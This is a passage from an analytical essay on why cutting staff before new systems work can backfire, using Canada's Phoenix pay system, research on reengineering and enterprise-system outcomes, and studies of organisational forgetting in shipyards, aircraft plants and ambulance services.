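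Handling 184,000 files at 150 per advisor takes about 1,230 advisors, slightly more than the number of positions the government had set out to eliminate. For the plan to work with 460 advisors, the software had to multiply each advisor's output by about 2.7 as soon as it arrived. The government had budgeted for savings starting in the 2016–17 financial year. That year began on 1 April 2016, after the first group of departments had switched to Phoenix but before the second. Goss Gilroy later advised against expecting savings until well after a system is in use.

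### The functions and tests that disappeared

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost 274 million dollars to build and introduce, but the government had approved 155 million in 2009. The responsible department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, did not ask for more money. Its three Phoenix executives worked with IBM to shrink the project until it fitted the budget.

The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including processing requests for retroactive pay (for example, when an employee had temporarily filled a superior's job) and calculating some kinds of pay automatically. They planned to add the functions after all 101 departments and agencies had switched. They also shortened the gap between switching the first group of departments and the second from seven months to two, which left little time to learn from the first.

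The Auditor General checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said advisors would need at the start. Thirty were missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed the department's tests, and the department had not retested them. Roughly four in ten of the sampled functions were therefore missing or had failed their last test. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole, and the pay advisors never finished their own final round of tests.

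The executives did not recalculate the savings after any of these reductions. They kept the target of 400 files per advisor, which assumed that software would do much of the routine work, even after removing some of the automation. If, hypothetically, a missing function added ten minutes of manual work to each file every month, 184,000 files would need about 30,700 more hours a month. At 1,600 hours a year per advisor, that is full-time work for about 230 people, half the advisors planned for Miramichi.

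### Pilots and parallel running

Two ordinary safeguards could have exposed these problems before they reached everybody's pay. In a pilot, one department moves to the new system while the others stay on the old one. The pilot shows whether staff can handle real cases with the new software, and limits the damage if they cannot. In parallel running, both systems calculate the same payroll for a time and staff compare the results. This is better at finding wrong amounts, because they have to explain every difference.

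The department had planned to pilot Phoenix with one department. Phoenix executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because the software was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and they had no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch. They kept the launch date, and the department did not assess what it would lose by cancelling the pilot.

The advice to run both systems in parallel came from Gartner, a technology consultancy. The Treasury Board Secretariat, the government's central management office, had hired Gartner after departments raised concerns. In its report, delivered on 11 February 2016, thirteen days before the launch, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It also recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay. The Auditor General found that the Phoenix executives did not consider these recommendations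 before they launched.

By then there might not have been enough staff to run the old and new systems in parallel. Parallel running takes more staff than either system alone, because people have to enter changes in both and investigate the differences. If the systems disagree about the pay of an employee who spent three weeks doing her manager's job, someone has to know the collective agreement well enough to say which amount is right, since either system could be wrong. At the old rate of 184 files per advisor, processing 184,000 files on the old system alone would have taken 1,000 advisors. Miramichi had fewer than half that, and many of them were new.

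At a meeting of more than 30 senior officials on 29 January 2016, the department gave this shortage as a reason to launch Phoenix. It said that if it delayed, it would lack the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system running. This is the clearest evidence in either case that cutting staff early can make a bad launch harder to avoid. The people who said this wanted to launch, and they told the same meeting that the known problems were solved or being dealt with, so they may have exaggerated. But the number of files per advisor supports their claim.

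Goss Gilroy drew 17 lessons from the project. The last is to plan the workforce change as a separate project, "ensuring the necessary workforce capacity, expertise and corporate memory are available" until the change is complete. Another is to launch only after a broad range of real users have tried the whole system on realistic cases and someone independent has confirmed that it works.

### Who told the deputy minister

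The department's deputy minister, its most senior civil servant, was responsible for ensuring proper oversight of the project. Phoenix executives or their subordinates chaired most of the project's many committees, and all the information about the project that reached the deputy minister came through the three executives. Three different people served as deputy minister during the seven-year project, which probably made oversight harder. Deputy ministers from the other departments, who were legally responsible for paying their own staff, had no role in the oversight structure.

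Bad news did not get out through audits or outside review either. The department's internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix but carried out none. An outside firm, S.i. Systems, reviewed whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives helped write its interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch, even though its report described serious concerns about security and about untested contingency plans.

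Just before the January meeting, 14 departments and agencies, including some of the largest, told the department that they had significant concerns about training, testing and Miramichi's ability to process pay. On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister that everything was ready, without mentioning the Gartner report or the serious defects they knew about. Six days later the first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix without a written decision to proceed.

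The Auditor General questioned whether the executives fully understood how bad the problems were. They may have believed what they told the deputy minister, which makes a second source of information more important, because sincere mistakes are harder to catch than dishonest reports. The experienced advisors would have been a good source, since they could tell a minor defect from one that would stop people's pay. But the department asked only six departments and agencies to take part in the final testing and gave them vague instructions.

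### The results

On 6 April 2016, six weeks after the first departments switched, about 30 percent of employees had errors in their pay, and on 19 April 2017, 51 percent did. By the end of June 2017, the government had more than 494,500 pay requests waiting and over 520 million dollars in uncorrected pay errors, counting both underpayments and overpayments.

By then the department had opened satellite pay offices to add capacity. In 2017 the auditors sent 740 survey questionnaires to pay staff at these offices and at Miramichi, although the original plan had been for 550 positions. The government was now paying for more pay staff than planned, and the system was still less efficient than the one it had replaced.

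In September 2025, more than nine years after Phoenix launched, over 233,000 transactions were still outstanding. The estimated cost of replacing the system had passed 4.2 billion Canadian dollars, equal to sixty years of the savings the government had expected from Phoenix.

### What the cuts caused and what the software caused

Phoenix cannot have caused the fall in output at Miramichi before 2016, because the centre was still using the old software. Output per advisor had already dropped from 184 files to 150, outstanding requests were rising, and advisors were complaining about their workload. Part of this loss might have been temporary, since the centre was new and its advisors would probably have improved with practice. But the department gave them twice as many files and a new system before they could catch up.

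The software caused other failures. Phoenix could not process retroactive pay, and the Auditor General found that decisions to leave out functions like this one increased both errors and outstanding requests. Experienced advisors could not have prevented these errors, although they could have corrected more of them. The department told the January meeting that it had manual solutions for more than 100 outstanding defects, each of which added work for an office already short of staff. The staff shortage and the software defects made each other worse, so the damage cannot be divided neatly between them.

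The Auditor General blamed project management and oversight, and Goss Gilroy blamed the government's underestimate of how complicated the change was. Neither named the job cuts as the main cause. Both explanations are convincing, and the new software would still have paid many people wrongly even if the government had kept all 1,200 advisors. But keeping them would have let the government stay on the old system until the new one worked. These executives probably would not have used that option, given how many other warnings they disregarded.

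A better test would compare the 46 departments and agencies that relied on Miramichi with the 55 that kept their own advisors. Both groups switched to Phoenix, but the 55 did not lose experienced staff to the move. If the 55 made far fewer pay errors, or cleared them much faster, the loss of experienced advisors was mostly to blame, whereas similar error rates would point mostly to the software. The comparison would have to account for the complexity of each department's pay, since a small agency with one collective agreement is easier to pay than a prison service with staff on shifts.

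## What reengineering and enterprise systems did to performance

U S West and Phoenix are documented in detail because they went badly enough for public bodies to investigate them, so they are poor evidence of how the average project turned out. People usually cite a failure rate of 50 to 70 percent for reengineering projects, a figure that began as a guess and has circulated in management writing for more than thirty years.

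### The 70 percent failure rate

In *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and Champy, the founders of reengineering, gave an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50 to 70 percent of organisations that took it up did not achieve the dramatic results they intended. Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026) cites the estimate while tracing a similar claim about lean manufacturing. Hammer and Champy did not write that these projects had lost money or made anything worse. A company that set out to halve the cost of handling insurance claims, but cut it by a fifth, would count among those that fell short.

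Later writers dropped the qualifications. In 2000, Kleiner's column in strategy+business reported that a series of studies had "established" that 70 percent or more of reengineering initiatives had made things worse. *Do business process reengineering projects payoff?* (Ozcelik, 2010) cites that column for the statement that nearly 70 percent had "actually failed". The claim also spread beyond reengineering. In the Harvard Business Review in 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called it a "brutal fact" that about 70 percent of all change initiatives fail. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* points out that they gave no source.

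In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes of Brighton Business School examined five of the most prominent sources for the 70 percent figure: Hammer and Champy's book, Beer and Nohria's article, a work by the management writer John Kotter, and articles from the consultancies Bain and McKinsey. He concluded that there was "no valid and reliable empirical evidence" for it, but the figure stayed in use. In the same journal and the same year, Burnes and Jackson's *Success and failure in organizational change* claimed "substantial evidence" for a 70 percent failure rate. Ten years later, Schwarz and colleagues cited Hughes as having claimed that change fails, and he wrote another article to object.

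According to StrategyU, Hammer also objected, writing in 1995 that reengineering has no inherent failure rate. But the failure figure was useful to consultants, including those who had helped to create it. Entrepreneur's *Debunked* argues that large consulting firms kept repeating it because clients who expect to fail on their own are more likely to pay for help.

Hughes showed that nobody had measured the failure rate, so it may have been high. Surveys of executives do not settle the matter, because the results depend so much on the question. Ozcelik cites a survey by the consultants Arthur D. Little in which 85 percent of executives were dissatisfied with their reengineering projects. In the 1994 survey of 100 Fortune 500 companies that PMI reported, many companies said their costs, profits and customer service had improved, but 68 percent said the projects had harmed their workforce, for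 example by making people more afraid of losing their jobs.

A reliable measure of reengineering's failure rate would require a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results, a definition of success fixed in advance, and a check several years later. Researchers have not done this. The next best evidence comes from studies of what happened to the profits and sales of companies that tried reengineering.

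### Large companies before and after reengineering

Ozcelik took the companies on Fortune's 1998 list of the 1,000 largest in America and searched the press for announcements of reengineering projects between 1985 and 2000. Of the 832 companies with usable data for 1984 to 2004, 93 had announced a project. Ozcelik compared each company's results during and after a project with its results in other years, adjusting for size, computer budget, advertising, market share, industry conditions, and good and bad years in the economy as a whole.

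Ozcelik measured sales per employee and profit as a share of the company's assets and of its shareholders' equity. None of the three changed detectably during the projects as a whole, and all three were higher afterwards. The gain in sales per employee was modest. For a company with 20,000 employees, the estimate implies about 4 percent, or just over 1 percent if Ozcelik counted employees in thousands, as the study's financial database does. Consultants had promised far larger gains, but in single processes, and a large improvement in one department can have little effect on company-wide results. Even Ford's cut in accounts payable removed only a few hundred jobs from an enormous company.

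Of the 93 projects, 37 dealt with one function, such as records management or the sales force, and 56 affected several departments. Only the narrower projects had statistically significant gains afterwards. The method's supporters had led companies to expect otherwise. The 1993 CNN Money article had advised them to save reengineering for big processes, such as developing new products, rather than try it somewhere safe and insignificant. Ozcelik suggests that the risk of failure grows beyond a certain scope. That may be right, but the paper reports no direct test of whether the narrow projects beat the broad ones. The estimated gains from broad projects were also positive, but they were smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

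Altinkemer, Ozcelik and Ozdemir (2011), in *Productivity and Performance Effects of Business Process Reengineering*, used a longer run of data (1987 to 2008) and looked at the start of projects separately. Return on assets fell significantly in the year a project began. Performance then improved, but the gains shrank over time. Company-wide projects hurt performance more in the first year than narrower ones did, and there was no clear evidence that they did better later. These results can be reconciled with Ozcelik's earlier analysis, which treated all the years of a project as one period, so a bad first year could be hidden by the average. Because the two papers share an author and a method, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

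### Which companies are missing

Both papers cover only projects that could be found and companies that could be followed, and this probably matters more than any of the statistical adjustments. Ozcelik concedes that the study may have missed some projects, but only 11 percent of the companies in the sample had announced one, while 60 to 80 percent of companies in surveys from the mid-1990s reported using reengineering. Even if those surveys exaggerated a great deal, hundreds of the companies that Ozcelik treated as not having reengineered probably had.

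Unannounced projects at the comparison companies could make Ozcelik's estimate too low or too high. If those projects were as successful as the announced ones, the comparison companies were gaining too, and the true benefit of reengineering is larger than the estimate. If companies tended to announce the projects they were confident about, the estimate is too high.

The worst outcomes are the most likely to be missing from the 1998 list. Ozcelik included every company on the list, whether or not it had reengineered, to avoid selection bias. But a company that reengineered in 1991 and then went bankrupt, shrank or sold itself to a competitor was no longer on it in 1998. Projects abandoned halfway also have no completion date, so the years "after the project" mostly describe finished projects.

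A survey of hospital chief executives avoided some of this by asking organisations directly, including any that had never issued a press release. *Does reengineering really work?* (Walston, Burns and Kimberly, 2000) used a survey from 1996 and 1997 that drew replies from about 30 percent of American metropolitan acute care hospitals with at least 100 beds. The chief executives reported what their hospitals had reengineered over the previous five years, and the researchers compared the change in each hospital's cost per patient day with the change among its local competitors.

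Reengineering alone did not improve a hospital's relative costs, and without efforts to coordinate the change it may have made them worse. Hospitals did better when they had steering committees and project teams, put the process for making changes in writing, and closely involved executives in the core of the work. The survey relied on chief executives' imperfect memories of the previous five years, and those whose projects had gone well may have been more likely to respond. But the cost figures came from separate annual data, not from the executives' own reports of savings.

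Published accounts of hospital projects were less reliable. A 1998 review of the health care literature, *Reengineering: deja vu all over again*, found little evidence for claims that reengineering would cut hospitals' costs and improve care. A later review, *Towards an organisation-wide process-oriented organisation of care*, found four redesigns with before-and-after figures. Two of these reported only efficiency improvements for particular patient groups or departments, so readers could not tell whether the rest of the hospital had gained or lost.

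### Companies that bought enterprise systems

Enterprise systems are easier to study than reengineering because the seller keeps records. For *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) obtained from SAP a list of all US buyers of its main package between 1986 and 1998, with the dates of purchase and first use. They matched these records to the published accounts of about 350 companies.

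Companies that bought enterprise systems were between 2 and 4 percent more productive than other listed companies. Their productivity, measured by value added (sales minus the cost of materials), was 3.6 percent higher during installation and then fell by 4.7 percent. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero in the full sample, but the fall was significant in the smaller group of large companies for which the researchers also had data on computers.

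That is the opposite of what one would expect if installing the software is the hard part. Hitt and colleagues suggest that parts of a system may have been working before the company declared the project complete, and that companies were also cutting costs in ways that save money quickly, such as holding less stock or using fewer suppliers. The later fall might reflect the cost of maintaining the system, or less flexibility. Their data end in 1998, when many systems were new, so they had few observations from after completion.

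Investors were more enthusiastic, valuing companies that had bought the system about 13 percent higher than others with similar assets. Among the largest companies, the difference shrank to less than 3 percent after the researchers accounted for other computer spending. SAP supplied the data, and Wu was his university's liaison with the company, but the financial results came from audited accounts that SAP did not control.

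Hitt and colleagues considered reverse causality a serious concern. A company with money to spare may buy expensive software and perform well because it had the money. *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, a 2007 draft paper by Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, tested this with records of 698 companies from 1998 to 2005. The records separated the date a company bought a system from the date it started using it, often a year or more later. If prosperous companies buy the software, performance should already be good at the time of purchase, whereas if the software improves performance, the improvement should come only when people start using it.

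Buying an enterprise system was not associated with better performance, and profits were about 12 percent lower around the time of purchase, a difference roughly equal to the cost of the software. Once the system was in use, sales per employee were about 10 percent higher, and companies turned over their stock faster and collected money from customers sooner, but profits did not rise.

This is good evidence that rich companies being more likely to buy the software does not explain the gains, but there are two reasons for caution. Some companies bought the software but never managed to use it, so those that went live were the ones competent or persistent enough to finish. The profit figures also omit years in which companies lost money, because Aral and colleagues analysed the logarithm of profit, and a loss has no logarithm. Their main profit analysis used only 3,160 of their 4,327 annual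 profit records, and most of the missing quarter were presumably losses.

The gain in sales per employee may not mean that companies became more efficient. When Aral and colleagues measured output against all the main inputs, not just employees, they found no improvement. A company that closes its warehouse and pays a contractor to store its goods has the same sales with fewer employees, so its sales per employee rise even if it is no more efficient than before.

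Some of the companies later bought further packages for managing suppliers and customers, and those companies accounted for most of the gain in sales per employee. The ones with only the basic system had slightly lower sales per employee and lower profits. Aral and colleagues think that companies that did well with the first system bought more, while the disappointed ones stopped there. If so, an average gain of 10 percent combines some large successes with many projects that gained nothing.

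### The productivity J-curve

The dates in these studies matter because a project can lower a company's productivity for a year or more before raising it. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve because measured productivity falls while a firm reorganises around a technology and later rises, roughly tracing the letter J.

A hypothetical office has 100 staff, who each process 1,000 orders a year. Its managers take 20 of them off their normal work for a year to design a new process, test the software and learn to use it. The other 80 process 80,000 orders, so output per person falls by a fifth, although everyone is working as hard as before. The count of orders leaves out the useful work the 20 have done. The next year, the new process lets each person handle 1,300 orders, so 77 people can do the work that used to take 100. The staff time saved in the second year makes up for the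 time lost in the first, but a manager who judged the project after one year would have cancelled it.

Besides this gap in the accounts, performance really does fall while people are new to a system. McAfee measured the loss in 2002 at an American high-tech manufacturer that switched everyone involved in filling customer orders to an enterprise system at the same time and changed little else about the work. Orders immediately took longer to fill, and more of them arrived late. Performance then improved along a learning curve and, after several months, was significantly better than before the switch. McAfee found that changes in the number of orders, production, stock, staff or new products could not explain the pattern.

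Because the company had barely redesigned its processes, the dip came mostly from the software and from people learning to use it. Nicolaou and Bhattacharya (2006) list the usual explanations for such dips, including work more complicated than planned, users who do not understand the system, and too little training and testing. Companies spend little on the people who have to learn the system. According to Hitt and colleagues, consultants accounted for 60 percent of the cost of a typical project, while training and the company's own staff together accounted for 10 percent.

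Not every company has a dip. Cotteleer and Bendoly (2006), in *Order Lead-Time Improvement Following Enterprise Information Technology Implementation*, studied a firm they call Tristen Corporation, where the time needed to fill an order had been stable but improved as soon as the system went into use and kept improving. With one manufacturer on each side, these studies show that both outcomes can happen, but not which is more common. Results from large samples are also mixed. Altinkemer and colleagues found the J shape, with the dip in the year reengineering began, while Hitt and colleagues found gains first and a loss afterwards.

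Enterprise systems can take years to produce benefits. Surveys that Hitt and colleagues cite found that installation took 21 months on average, and that benefits took an average of 31 months to begin. Aral and colleagues report that Scientific-Atlanta, an electronics manufacturer, decided to buy an enterprise system in 1992, bought one in December 1994, and had the whole system in use in January 1997, just over two years after the purchase.

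Managers can also misuse the idea by claiming that a failing project is at the bottom of the J, since successful and failing projects can both have a bad first year. McAfee's manufacturer recovered within months, while Phoenix's pay errors were more widespread after a year than in the first weeks. To tell whether it is recovering, a company needs to measure errors and delays before the change and regularly afterward.

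The dip is also the worst time to be short of staff. Suppose the managers of the imaginary office had forecast 1,300 orders per person and cut the staff to 77 on the first day. With 20 people working on the new process, the remaining 57 could handle 57,000 orders, leaving 43,000 customers waiting. Even if the forecast were correct, the cut would have come a year before the productivity gain that was meant to justify it. The managers would probably then move people off the project to deal with the backlog, which would delay the new process further. The same would happen with a new process that relied on AI if the office's own staff had to test the AI system and correct its mistakes while orders kept arriving.

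### Changing the technology and the organisation together

The best argument for reengineering is that companies gained most when they changed their technology and their organisation together. Economists call computers and some ways of working complementary, because each makes the other more valuable. For example, a clerk who can see a customer's whole record is more useful if she can also decide on a refund, but giving her that authority is of little use, and possibly dangerous, if she cannot see the record.

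An article in strategy+business describes a major credit card company that made this mistake. It redesigned its customer service and gave its representatives the power to make key credit decisions, but not access to the information they needed. The company had changed the organisation but not the technology, the reverse of the mistake Hammer complained about in 1990.

Several studies support the argument that the benefits of information technology depend partly on how a company organises its work. Hitt and colleagues cite earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Hitt that found higher productivity in companies that invested more in redesigning their processes and aimed more of their computer spending at quality and convenience for customers. Other research they cite found that computers were worth more in companies with skilled workers, teams and decentralised decisions. Ozcelik cites a study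 of health care organisations in which spending on information technology raised revenue when reengineering accompanied it. *Strategic predictors of successful enterprise system deployment* examined 60 Fortune 1000 companies that had adopted enterprise systems in 1999 and 2000. Reengineering the company to suit the software, rather than changing the software to suit the company, was among the significant predictors of success.

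Well-managed companies complicate this argument because they are more likely to redesign their processes, install software competently and make money whether or not they do either. A survey of 60 adopters cannot separate the effect of redesign from the effect of good management. Comparing a company with its own past, as Ozcelik did, controls for differences between companies that stay the same over time, but not for changes that coincide with the redesign, such as a new chief executive who starts it and improves other things in the same year.

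Some of the detailed results do not fit the argument well either. McAfee's manufacturer performed better than before, although it had changed little apart from its software. If complementary changes were essential, its performance should not have improved. Hitt and colleagues compared companies by which parts of the SAP package they had installed. Companies with only the core parts for manufacturing, finance and information systems were no more productive than companies without the software, while those that had added the part for managing personnel were about 8 percent more productive. Hitt and colleagues thought that companies with the personnel software might also manage people in more modern ways, which would fit the theory. But companies with just one part, or an unusual pair, were about 9 percent more productive, although they had changed the least.

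The evidence supports a narrower claim, that redesigning work and introducing new technology together can improve performance. In the studies of large companies it did so on average, among companies that finished. In the hospital study, whether costs ended up lower or higher depended on how the organisation went about the change. None of these studies shows that a radical redesign does better than a modest one, and Ozcelik's narrower projects did at least as well as the broad ones.

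### Cutting jobs without redesigning the work

Layoffs were easier to study, since companies publish the number of people they employ. *Financial consequences of employment-change decisions in major US corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) examined 5,479 changes in employment, both increases and cuts, at companies in the Standard & Poor's 500 index between 1980 and 1994. It compared each company's return on assets and share performance with its industry average.

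Companies that only cut staff did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry average. Those that also restructured their assets, for example by selling a division or closing a plant, did better. Cascio (2002), in *Responsible Restructuring*, a book on alternatives to layoffs, extended the study to eighteen years and again found that companies that downsized were not more profitable than those that did not.

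When a company sells a plant, the plant's work leaves along with its workers. Ford's redesign of accounts payable was a different kind of change, but it also removed work along with jobs. A company that only cuts staff still has all the work to do.

The companies that cut jobs may have been in worse shape than their competitors to begin with, in which case matching the industry average would be an achievement. *Examining the Incidence of Downsizing and Its Effect on Establishment Performance* deals with part of this objection by separating downsizing from job cuts that followed a fall in demand. It also uses data from individual workplaces, where small changes are easier to see than in the accounts of a huge company. Downsizing lowered labour costs per employee, but also sales per employee.

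Sales per employee falls after a job cut only if sales drop by a larger proportion than the workforce. In the studies by Ozcelik and by Aral and colleagues, sales per employee rose after companies finished a redesign or started using a new system. These studies covered different companies in different years, so the comparison is rough, but it is the clearest sign in this literature that redesign produced gains beyond the savings from having fewer people.

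None of these researchers recorded whether the staff left before or after the new process worked. Their results show that cutting jobs alone did not improve performance on average and that finishing a redesign improved it modestly, but not how much a company lost by cutting jobs too early. Some of that loss can be inferred, because a company that dismisses staff in expectation of a redesign and then abandons the redesign has only cut jobs.

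## How fast organisations forget

A company that cuts staff before its redesign works loses part of what those people learned doing the old job. Economists call the loss of accumulated production experience organisational forgetting. They infer it from rises in cost or error that nothing else explains. Most of their evidence comes from shipyards and aircraft plants, which recorded the labour hours spent on each unit.

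### The learning curve with forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the cost of building an airframe fell as a manufacturer built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve", in which the labour and materials needed per unit fall by 20 percent each time total past output doubles. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright offered three explanations for the pattern and was careful not to call it a learning curve. Costs can also fall for reasons other than experience, such as better machines.

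The standard curve counts every unit a firm has ever made, so a plane from ten years ago teaches as much as one from last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace that total with a stock of experience that shrinks unless the firm keeps working:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

c(t) = aK(t)^(−b)

K(t) is the firm's stock of experience in month t, measured in units of output, and q(t) is the number of units it makes that month. The retention rate λ (lambda) is the share of last month's experience that survives into this month, so λ = 1 means no forgetting. In the second equation, c(t) is the cost of making one unit, a is a constant that sets the scale, and b is how steeply cost falls as experience grows. With b = 0.32, doubling K multiplies the unit cost by about 0.80. This is Wright's curve, which engineers also call an 80 percent learning curve.

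A hypothetical insurance office settles 100 claims a month and has λ = 0.96. Its experience levels off at 2,500 claims, where the 4 percent it forgets each month equals the 100 claims it gains. Then new software takes over, and the staff settle no claims for a year. Their experience falls to 0.96^12, or 61 percent, of what it was. If the software fails and the office goes back to the old process, each claim costs about 17 percent more than before, since 0.61^(−0.32) is 1.17.

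Suppose instead that the office keeps its old process, but some of its staff leave and take 45 percent of its experience with them. The cost of a claim immediately rises by about 21 percent, since 0.55^(−0.32) is 1.21. If the remaining staff and some recruits keep settling 100 claims a month, the cost is still about 11 percent above its old level a year later.

Premature delegation can combine staff loss with lack of practice. If the staff leave and the software handles every claim for a year, about a third of the experience remains, and each claim costs about 42 percent more than before when the organisation returns to the old process.

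On this curve, the drop in files per advisor at Miramichi, from 184 to 150, corresponds to losing about 47 percent of the experience, so a loss of 45 percent is less extreme than it may sound.

### Ships and aircraft

The best-known estimates come from the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge acquired through production "depreciates rapidly". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts the 1990 paper's estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard would keep only 3 to 14 percent of its experience after a year without building ships.

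Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". He adjusted for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel needs more hours per ship, which looks like forgetting in cruder data.

Later writers report Thompson's figure differently. Hidalgo gives it as a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 percent of the experience after a year. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet 2011) cites him for 35 percent left after a year. Losing 3.5 percent a month would mean losing 35 percent over the year, so the paper may have given the share lost as the share kept. Either way, the shipyard evidence no longer supports the claim that firms forget almost everything within a year.

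The aircraft evidence is more detailed. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 airliner, of which the company built 250 between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell as expected to 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken, and then rose.

Airlines' orders were erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. When output falls, manufacturers usually lay off workers, and they often cannot rehire them when orders return. A learning curve without forgetting fits the first 112 planes well but not the rest. When Benkard allowed experience to fade in the model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters.

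He estimated λ at 0.96 a month, the same figure as in the insurance example. But his learning curve was about twice as steep as Wright's, with b around 0.63, because a firm that constantly forgets must learn quickly for its costs to fall at all. On that curve, a year without output would raise unit cost by about 36 percent.

Forgetting is hard to see while output is steady. Benkard notes that the same records could fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting. An office with steady work would have the same difficulty, and might find out how fast it forgets only after an interruption.

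Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, dispute this reading of Lockheed's costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, in the 1980s. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes their two tests. The first compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly after the strikes and soon returned to normal, which they took to mean that individual workers had forgotten a little but the organisation had not. They then built a model of McDonnell Douglas's costs that included strikes, shortages of parts, and airliners grounded for maintenance, whose owners may demand parts from unfinished planes. The model included no organisational forgetting, yet it closely matched actual costs.

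The strike comparison is weak evidence about layoffs because strikers come back, and supervisors who know the work keep production running while they are away. After a large job cut, the workers may not return, and those supervisors may be gone too.

The argument about parts shortages is more serious. Benkard tested the 1977 strike as an explanation and rejected it, partly because hours per plane peaked again in 1980, but he had almost no data on materials. Kleiner and colleagues also lacked Lockheed's records of parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Shortages probably caused some of the rise in Lockheed's hours, which would make the forgetting estimate of 4 percent a month too high. An insurance office does not depend on deliveries of parts, so this part of the rise would not carry over to it.

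### Departures and fading skill

Benkard knew how many hours went into each plane but not who had worked them, so he could not tell whether Lockheed lost experience because people left or because those who stayed got out of practice. A company planning cuts can reduce the first kind of loss by keeping people, but it can reduce the second only by giving them work.

David and Brachet could separate the two because their records named the paramedic on each of the roughly 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert until the patient reached hospital, which averaged 36 minutes, and adjusted for the injury, place, treatment and time of day. Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so experienced crews do not systematically get the harder cases. As a check, David and Brachet ran the same analysis on the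 time dispatchers took to alert a crew, which paramedics cannot affect, and found no sign of learning or forgetting.

Overall, the ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about one-fourth after a year. Each quarter, they kept 77 percent of the experience of paramedics who stayed and 37 percent of that of paramedics who had left. When an average paramedic left and a novice took over, about 62 percent of the forgetting came from the departure and 38 percent from fading skill.

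Earlier researchers tried to detect the effect of departures by adding hiring and departure rates to their models, with mixed results. David and Brachet explain why this can fail. Two firms that each replace one paramedic have the same turnover, even if one lost a veteran and the other a beginner. In their data, the rates added nothing once they accounted for who had left. This is a reason to distrust headcount as a measure of what a company has lost.

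The ambulance companies forgot much faster than Lockheed, but forgetting did them much less harm. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience finished a run only about 40 seconds sooner, which implies that losing three-quarters of their experience would add roughly two minutes. Two minutes can matter to a badly injured patient, but Lockheed's costs were far more sensitive to experience. The damage from forgetting depends on b as well as λ, and it is small for tasks that people learn quickly or never get much better at.

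### Why a cut can remove more than its share

When a company offers buyouts (payments to staff who agree to leave), it sets the number of departures, but the staff decide who goes. People near a pension have good reason to accept, and so do those who can easily find another job. Similarly, when U S West merged its offices, it lost staff it had meant to keep.

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 20 have worked there for 25 years and 80 for five. If the 20 veterans take a buyout, the office loses a fifth of its staff and 56 percent of its combined years of service (500 of 900).

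The forgetting formula gives a much smaller loss. At λ = 0.96, a person who has worked steadily for 25 years holds experience worth 25 months of output, and someone with five years holds almost 23, because the formula discounts nearly all of the veterans' older work. By this count, the veterans take about 21 percent of the experience with them, hardly more than their share of the headcount. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because λ for a whole firm already includes the effect of past departures, and a person who stays in a job forgets more slowly than λ implies.

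The formula also counts every claim as one unit, so a kind of claim that arrives once in five years adds no more to measured experience than a routine one. Much of a veteran's tacit knowledge concerns such rare cases. Losing it might not raise the average cost of a claim, but might lead to one expensive mistake years later. The learning-curve studies could easily miss this.

Some employees who survive a layoff resign later. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, found that companies that downsized had higher rates of voluntary departure afterwards. These companies then lose more people than they planned, and have even less say over who resigns than over who is laid off.

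When people leave, those who stay also lose colleagues they used to consult. Littler and Innes (2003), in *Downsizing and Deknowledging the Firm*, call the effect of downsizing on a company's stock of knowledge "deknowledging". Fisher and White (2000), in *Downsizing in a Learning Organization*, argue that the damage need not be proportional to the number of people lost, because much of an organisation's knowledge lies in the relationships between its people.

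A staff cut can remove a larger share of an organisation's working relationships than of its people. A team of 20 contains 190 possible pairs. If five people leave, the remaining 15 form 105 pairs, so a 25 percent cut removes about 45 percent of the pairs. Most pairs in a real office rarely speak, so this figure overstates the typical loss. But it understates the loss when the person leaving was the only one who knew whom to call in another department.

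The people who remain may also end up in unfamiliar jobs. Lockheed's union contract included "bumping rights", which let senior workers facing a layoff take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace those below them. The rules also applied to promotions. Benkard reports that a single opening could move as many as ten people, each of whom had to learn a new position. At companies without such a contract, dividing the work of departed staff among those who remain has a similar effect.

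### Forgetting on purpose

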